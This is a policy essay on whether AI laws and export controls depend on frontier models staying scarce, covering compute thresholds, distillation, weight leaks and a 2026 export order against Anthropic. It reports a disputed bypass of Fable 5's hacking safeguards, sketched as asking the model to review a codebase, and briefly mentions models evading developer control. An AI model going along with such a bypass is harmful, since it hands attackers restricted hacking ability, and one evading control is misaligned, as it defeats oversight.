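# Whether AI policy assumes frontier models are unique and hard to replicate, and what follows if they are not

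## What it means for an AI model to be unique or replicable

A frontier model is an AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies build most of these models, at great expense, and governments have started writing rules for them and for the chips used to produce them. Many of those rules do much good only while the models are scarce. If a government bans a company from selling its best model abroad, and a competitor in another country releases an equally capable one a few months later, the company loses foreign sales while the ban delays foreign access to that level of capability by only a few months. Investors also benefit from scarcity, because a company can charge well above cost for a model only while customers have no equal alternative.

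Replicating a model means reaching the same capability by another route, whether or not the new model resembles the old one internally. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, Kembery (2024) calls the assumptions behind most existing policy "Big Compute": that powerful models are few, costly, hard to replicate, and trained in data centres too large to hide. Kembery expected smaller and more open models to undermine those assumptions. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) think that rules aimed at individual models will stay useful, but point out that such rules largely depend on closed models staying ahead of those anyone can download.

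### Weights, compute and the frontier

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. Developers feed the network vast quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, estimates that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of weights. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating any of the work that produced it.

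Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold every year since 2020. Compute gets so much attention, and a place in several laws, because it can be expressed as a number and is a fair guide to what a model can do. It is an imperfect guide, though, because recent improvements, Bengio and colleagues report, have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the main training stage and from letting models compute for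 longer when they answer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stronger term because it implies that the developer has also published the training data and code, which most open-weight developers have not done. For a regulator, the main difference between closed and open-weight models is control. The owner of a closed model can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or fix a fault. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

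The word "frontier" is used in two ways. Sexton applies it to whichever models currently lead, and in May 2026 counted seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early regulatory proposal, used an older definition: highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that newer ones have overtaken is no longer at the frontier in Sexton's sense, but it can still meet the older definition because it keeps any dangerous abilities it had, such as being able to help an amateur make a weapon.

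### Three claims about uniqueness

Someone who calls a frontier model unique may mean that its weights are secret, so nobody outside the developer has them. They may mean that its capability is exclusive, so only one model, or very few, can do the thing in question. Or they may mean that builders are scarce, because only a few organisations have the money, chips and people to make such a model. People easily confuse these claims, and often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

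A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still lose exclusive access to its capabilities. OpenAI offered o1, a model that worked through problems step by step, without releasing its weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with weights free to download. Bengio and colleagues describe R1's performance as comparable to o1's on a number of benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Nobody has shown that o1's weights ever left OpenAI.

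Similar test scores do not prove that two models are equal at everything, and the tie did not last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models a few months later, and that DeepSeek then came close again with an update to R1. Still, OpenAI's security could have kept that level of reasoning out of circulation only briefly.

There is better evidence that few developers can build frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and by 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Leading developers also have enormous computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five of them at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a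 widely used AI chip. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) 0.6 million. The error ranges are wide, and much of this capacity is used to serve customers rather than to train models. But Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million such chips could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

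Very few organisations can assemble that. But Sexton placed both Mistral and DeepSeek at the frontier, and neither is among the five big spenders. Sexton's frontier list may be generous, since it has no stated cut-off. Even so, the fact that few organisations spend heavily does not mean that there are few capable models.

Even when only a few companies can build frontier models, several may develop the same capability within weeks of one another. If five do, a regulator can still easily identify whom to inspect, but the small number of companies does little to support a policy that depends on only one of them having the capability.

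### Four routes by which a capability spreads

The most direct way to replicate a model is to obtain its weights, through theft, a leak or a deliberate release. Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), observe that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but leaks have happened. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

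Replication is slower when another developer independently trains a model to the same level, using its own chips, data and staff. Anderljung and colleagues count about seven months between OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and DeepMind's development of Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 across a wide range of tests. They count about two years between DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold, an open equivalent.

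Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so it works on closed models too. Bengio and colleagues conclude that because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can speed up the spread of capabilities that leading models already have.

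A weaker model can also do a stronger one's work if it has a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, divides its task and checks its work. Designing a good scaffold takes skill, but Goemans and colleagues note that the design spreads freely once it is known. Using more computing power when a model runs has a similar effect, within limits. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Alibaba model, with about four billion weights, that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when a new technique let it combine many attempts at a problem.

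A model's weights stop being secret only if they are stolen or released. Independent training, distillation and scaffolding can produce a different system that does the same job without taking the original weights, so a developer with perfect security would still face all three. They also limit what a thief can gain. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who stole a model's weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That would be true if the adversary had no other way to catch up for years. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind closed ones at "only several months". In general ability, the theft would therefore put the adversary months ahead of models that anyone can download. The lag could be much longer in some particular skill, and the theft would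 be more useful there.

### Why timing matters

Most capabilities probably spread, given enough time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why with a hypothetical "Capability X". Chips and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. The developer with the largest budget reaches X first. After further improvement, a developer with a moderate budget reaches X too, so X is no longer exclusive, but by then the richer developer has moved on to something better.

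Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, if trends up to spring 2025 continue, more than 200 notable models will have been trained with over 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the first to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would have used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run at the time. These are extrapolations, and compute is a rough proxy for ability, but they show the same pattern, in which many models pass a fixed threshold while few come close to the largest.

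In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is a policy aim that concerns the best models of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Restrictions on chip exports might well serve a frontier target by reducing the number of players who can build the largest computing clusters. But Toner argues that they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, which may be enough once the dangerous capability requires little enough computing power.

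AI is usually compared with nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says non-proliferation, the policy of keeping a capability out of most hands, was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium a bomb needs keeps falling, until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land would be enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner thinks AI resembles that world, because a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

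The length of the delay matters, as does how people use it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. With a buffer of ten years, a country could replace vulnerable control systems, stockpile vaccines and perhaps negotiate a treaty, while restrictions on a few companies might provide most of the protection in the meantime. With three months, it could fix the worst vulnerabilities if someone gave it warning, but any new law would probably come into force after the capability had become widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for this kind of preparation partly on the ground that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

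The premise behind scarcity-based policy therefore has a strong form, that governments and developers can prevent copies, and a weak form, that copies will come but late enough for the delay to matter. Advocates do not always make clear which they hold. Toner reports that many who call for non-proliferation seem to want permanent prevention but, when pressed a little, turn out to want something more like a delay of a year or two in open releases.

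The strong form looks hard to defend for any fixed capability. In every example that Anderljung and colleagues list, others obtained the capability, after delays ranging from zero to about two years. They warned that these illustrative examples might not be typical, and the models involved cost far less than today's. But anyone who holds the strong form still has to explain how all four routes could be closed, and better security for the weights addresses only one of them.

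The weak form is easier to believe, but it is incomplete until someone says what the delay is for. Six months may be enough time to fix a flaw in a web browser but far too little to rebuild the control systems of a power grid. Whether it is long enough for a company to earn back several hundred million dollars depends on what customers will pay in the meantime.

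## Laws that single out models by training compute or developer size

A legislature regulating dangerous AI models must define them, usually before anyone has tested them. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute as their main test, and the two states also consider the developer's revenue. A model built with less compute can fall outside these laws even if it can do everything a covered model can. How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of each rule. Stopping one company from releasing a model with a dangerous ability achieves little if people can get the same ability elsewhere, but a duty to report accidents still produces reports from the developers it covers.

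### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. They must evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. As Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a model enters this category under Article 51 if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides that it has them. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the category.

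On paper, the Act can reach a cheaply trained model with dangerous abilities, because the Commission can designate it. Caputo doubts that this power will matter much in practice. Someone first has to choose which of many models to evaluate, and the EU's AI Office has few people to do it. Regulators can easily tell whether a model exceeds the compute threshold, so Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. He also suspects that regulators have been relying on having a few well-known developers to watch.

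Training runs are quickly outgrowing the European threshold. Grok 4 used an estimated fifty times that much compute. Article 51(3) provides for updates but has no automatic formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. This would keep the AI Office focused on the leading models. It would also lift the presumption from older models that are as capable as before, which makes sense if the law targets the frontier but not if it targets a fixed level of capability.

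Ansari finds that regulators rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. They also have no such way to tell whether a developer has stayed below a threshold by distilling another model or splitting up its training.

If a developer below the threshold released a model as capable as the covered ones, the Commission would still receive risk assessments and incident reports about the larger models. It could also designate the new model after noticing it. Until then, people could use the new model for requests that the larger models refuse.

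### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used compute thresholds to set who had to report to the government. Caputo gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace both figures with better definitions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

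The reporting rule gave the government information about large training runs. If a smaller model had matched the large models, the rule would still have covered those runs, but officials would have learned nothing from it about the smaller model. Ansari credits the order with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested its accuracy against developers determined to evade it.

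The 10²⁶ figure remained in use after the order ended. California and New York both adopted it, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill also used it but died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, compares the two states' laws and shows how closely New York followed California. Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

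These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents, and its law has no whistleblower section. Neither state requires outside audits or forbids the release of a dangerous model. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

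Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Several of its definitions determine how the law applies when a capability spreads.

Under the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could release one of the world's most capable models and face very few obligations. A developer that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a risk framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The clause on civil penalties for breaking these rules covers only large frontier developers.

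The Act does not exempt open-weight models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has deployed it. However, the duty to describe security for weights covers only "unreleased" ones.

It is less clear whether the law covers companies that modify an existing model. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after a model's main training, so Cooley advises companies doing such work to check whether they are covered. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, the law therefore doesn't cover a company that downloads a very large model and retrains it with little compute, even if the retraining removes the safeguards.

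The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's model, to show that its own model adds no danger. Cooley reports that New York copied the definition from California.

This wording makes sense because if each developer could excuse itself by naming another, soon nobody would have to assess anything. But a company may then have to assess and manage a risk that its own restraint can't reduce, because people can download another model that gives the same help.

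### What became of the clause on distilled models

The first version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model with more than $5 million of compute.

This clause would have missed most cheap copies, because the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. An outside company that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would have produced a frontier model under the Act without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that leading companies distil from their own flagship models. It also defined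 distillation as training a smaller model from a larger one, so it did not cover a copy as large as the original.

The replacement deleted the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's stated objection to the original bill, a general one, that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Under the current text, a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, excluding the compute that went into the model it learned from. The deletion probably makes little difference to copying by outsiders, because the old law would not have reached most of them either. But it does exempt the leading companies' own distilled models that fall below the threshold.

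The legislature also removed the Act's strongest rule, which barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Cooley says the amendment also removed an audit requirement and whistleblower protections, but neither is in the text Hochul signed in December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces both to the bill as introduced.

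### A voluntary review based on hacking ability

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) singles out models by their hacking ability, not their training compute. It tells federal agencies to develop a classified test of that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access to strengthen their defences.

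The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. A draft had allowed a wait of up to 90 days, which industry representatives argued would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. The threshold is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate". A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

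Testing a model's abilities directly is better than counting training operations, because a small model that hacks well could qualify however little it cost to train. But participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A foreign developer of open-weight models has little reason to volunteer. The NSA could download and test its model on the day of release, but by then the model would be available to everyone else too.

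The review is most useful for the first model to reach a new level of hacking ability. A month of government access, followed by early access for defenders, gives defenders a short head start on finding and fixing flaws. If attackers can already download an equally good model, another tool may still help defenders, but it doesn't give them a head start.

### Which provisions need scarcity

Most of these laws include some rules that depend on a capability staying rare and some that don't. The table sorts their main provisions by what they depend on, and gives the likely effect if there is an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover.

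| Provision | What it needs | Effect if an equal model is outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk (first RAISE Act, since repealed) | Scarcity | Does little against misuse, because users can switch models |
| Security for unreleased weights (California, New York) | Scarcity | Protects the company's property, but a thief gains little |
| Early access for government and chosen partners (Executive Order 14409) | Scarcity, for a month or more | Gives defenders a tool but no head start |
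| Published risk frameworks and model reports (California, New York) | Identifiable leaders | Still inform the public about covered models |
| Incident reports (EU, California, New York) | Identifiable leaders | Continue, but miss incidents involving the other model |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | Identifiable leaders | Still protects staff at covered companies |
| Reports on large training runs (2023 order, since revoked) | Identifiable leaders | Would still reveal the largest projects |
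| Hardening of government systems and shared repair of software flaws (Executive Order 14409) | Neither | Becomes more valuable |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking (Executive Order 14409) | Neither | Applies whichever model the criminal used |
| Rules for AI in particular uses, such as deciding access to education (EU) | Neither | Apply whichever model is involved |

The duty to reduce risks, which appears in the EU Act and in the frameworks that the two states require, doesn't fit in one row. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon depends on scarcity, because the person asking can try another model. But New York's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Preventing a company's own model from doing these things is worthwhile however many equally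 capable models exist, just as one airline's maintenance matters even though other airlines fly the same aircraft.

Even the rules against misuse keep some value when people can switch to other models. Many people will use whichever model is most convenient, and an open-weight model may take skill and hardware to run, so a safeguard on the most popular service can stop careless or impulsive misuse. It will do much less to stop a patient attacker, and probably only a patient attacker could carry out catastrophic misuse.

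The remaining provisions of the state laws mostly concern information. If capabilities spread, these laws would lose some coverage but still serve a purpose. The assumption that capabilities are scarce matters far more for controls on exporting models, which are meant to keep a capability away from particular people.

### Caputo's argument and the first-filter reply

Some rules depend only on being able to identify the leaders. Caputo argued in February 2025 that, to identify them, nearly every major frontier rule relied on the technical assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining, the main stage of training.

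While that was true, regulators had an easy task. They could estimate what the next model might do from "scaling laws", regularities that roughly predict how well a model will perform from the compute and data used to train it. They could also work out who was building it, because few companies could gather enough chips. But Caputo pointed to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, perhaps because good text was running short. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models such as o1 were improving by computing for longer on each answer.

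Caputo argued that if pretraining stopped producing gains, a compute threshold would no longer be a good indicator of a model's ability. The effect on the industry could be a bigger problem for regulators. The leading companies would all reach a ceiling, which he called the "pretraining frontier", and demand for chips would ease. Newcomers could then buy enough chips to reach the same ceiling, and a regulator used to watching a few companies would have to watch many, each trying a different way past it. Even a reporting rule would then be hard to apply, because officials would not know which companies to ask.

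Caputo considered this outcome uncertain because new techniques might revive pretraining. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute, both to answer prompts and to generate training data, so the richest companies might keep their advantage.

The evidence since then supports about half of the argument. Recent gains have come increasingly from methods other than pretraining, but a few companies still hold enormous computing capacity. A regulator can still make a short list of the biggest developers, but would have more trouble listing everyone who can match what those developers' models did a year earlier.

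California and New York have partly fixed the problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after pretraining ends. Their definitions still don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. Caputo thought the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that compute only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. Toner and Fist took a similar position in their summary of workshops held in 2023. They thought thresholds were useful because new capabilities were likely to appear first in models that took enormous compute, and because a high threshold automatically spares small developers. But they thought thresholds were unlikely to be a complete solution, because new methods might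 need less compute and strict duties would tempt developers to use creative accounting to stay under the threshold. They compared this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

Their remedy was to combine compute with other criteria, such as test results, development cost or the number of users. A regulator could start with a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to add models, or it could start with a broad definition and let developers show that they should be exempt.

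The reply works fairly well for the EU Act, because the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. It works badly for California and New York, whose laws cover only models above a compute threshold and then use a revenue test to exempt some developers from the heavier duties. A developer whose large model turns out to be harmless has wasted some effort on paperwork, but neither state has a second test to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous. New York's new AI office may write rules to implement the state's law, but the law does not expressly allow it to change the threshold. From 2028 the office can recommend amendments in its annual report.

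The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House of Representatives, would put the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations into federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that one section would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. If that reading is wrong, a state that wants to require incident reports for a dangerous model below the threshold might have to wait for Congress to change the definition.

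## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending an item to a foreign buyer. For decades American officials have used the term "foreign availability" when a buyer can get an equally good item from another country, and they have a written procedure for deciding when it exists. The European and state laws on frontier models have no equivalent. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two AI models through a private letter to one company, and it published no finding on whether other models had the same capability.

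### Foreign availability in American law

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, controls that the United States applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally "less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items", and so should be "limited for purposes of protecting specific United States national security and foreign policy ...". This discourages such controls but does not forbid them. The earlier Export Administration Act was stricter. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) reports that the act, as Congress amended it in 1988, allowed unilateral national security controls only on items with no foreign availability.

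The detailed test is in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires the Secretary of Commerce to determine that an item is "comparable in quality" to the controlled one, that it is "available-in-fact to a country, from a non-U.S. source", and that the supply is large enough to make the control or the denial of a licence "ineffective".

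The drafters had physical goods in mind, and some of these criteria are easy for an AI model to meet. An item is available in fact to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. Almost every country can get model weights that anyone can download. Quantity hardly matters for a file that people can copy without limit, although running many copies still takes chips. The source must be outside American jurisdiction, so a model from DeepSeek could count but one from OpenAI could not.

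Comparable quality is hard to establish. The regulation lists function and performance among the characteristics to compare, along with any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. So if officials restrict a model because it can hack, they should compare its hacking ability with that of foreign models, because similar scores on general benchmarks would not be enough to show comparable quality.

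If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government must normally lift the national security control or approve the licence. The President can override this, but must then "actively pursue negotiations" with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability. Such negotiations could work for machine tools, but no foreign government could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

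The procedure is also limited to items under national security controls, and it is old and slow. It still cites the 1979 Export Administration Act as its authority, and its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. When a company submits evidence of foreign availability and BIS opens an assessment, the Secretary has four months to decide. Open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones, so they could catch up before the assessment is finished.

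### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried a different way of taking availability into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Companies would need a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for some low-risk destinations and for recipients that met security conditions.

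BIS said it was controlling weights worldwide because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere at once. One benefit it listed was time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. This reasoning assumes only the weak form of the scarcity premise, in which each generation is scarce for a while but not forever.

The rule had two exemptions for capabilities that had already spread. BIS required no licence for the weights of open-weight models, following what it described as its general practice. ECCN 4E091 also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. As the National Law Review explains, this let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published larger open-weight models. Companies could freely export the weights of closed models below the threshold, on the sensible ground that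 foreigners could already download a model at least as big.

This second exemption in effect tested availability automatically, without a four-month assessment. It was also broader than the older test because published American models counted as well as foreign ones. But it compared models by training compute rather than capability. DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight rival to o1, came out the same month as the rule but could not have raised the threshold, because Epoch AI estimated that no model had yet passed 10²⁶ operations. An open-weight model that matched closed models through distillation or more efficient training would not have lifted the control on them.

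On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe the rule's present status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that BIS rescinded it, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the administration had abandoned the one export control written for AI models, along with its exemptions.

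### The order of June 12

Anthropic had warned about the hacking ability of its Mythos models and offered them only to vetted organisations. On June 9, 2026, it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

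Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

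Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell American users from foreign ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

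Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the 2018 Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get an item. It applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

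It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, since its customers never receive the weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The Diffusion Rule likewise put no new limits on access through a developer's service. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

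The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates that Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to access to its technology, because a foreign laboratory can replicate the model by distilling it from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of extracting capabilities this way. The essay considers the argument legally weak because the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

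The argument is stronger as policy. If competitors can copy a model through its public service, guarding the weights protects less than the Diffusion Rule assumed, and the government has more reason to restrict access. That reason is weaker if competitors could do nearly as well without the model's outputs.

### What the bypass unlocked

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's fuller case, in which Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

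If that was right, the government had good reason to act fast. Anyone with a Fable account might now be able to use abilities that Anthropic had considered dangerous enough to restrict, and Anthropic could still turn the models off because they were closed. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the finding of a military intelligence risk had a factual basis in the public record.

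Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

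Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter supporting Anthropic. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of June 14, including security chiefs and researchers at several large companies, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signatories said that users could get the same capability from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and from Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

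Stamos told Axios that he meant the ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. He said Fable could do this, but only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks. If the bypass gave users only the ability Stamos described, GPT-5.5 and Kimi are the right comparison. But the administration said it gave them the full abilities of Mythos, and in that case Kimi's ability to write a proof of concept would not show that it could do what the bypass allowed.

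The signatories were well qualified to judge, but many of them also wanted the models back for their own work. Most of the substitutes they named were American, and the government can restrict those too. Only Kimi could count as foreign availability under Part 768. Stamos was more cautious about the Chinese models than the letter was, telling Axios that they were not far behind Fable at analysing flaws.

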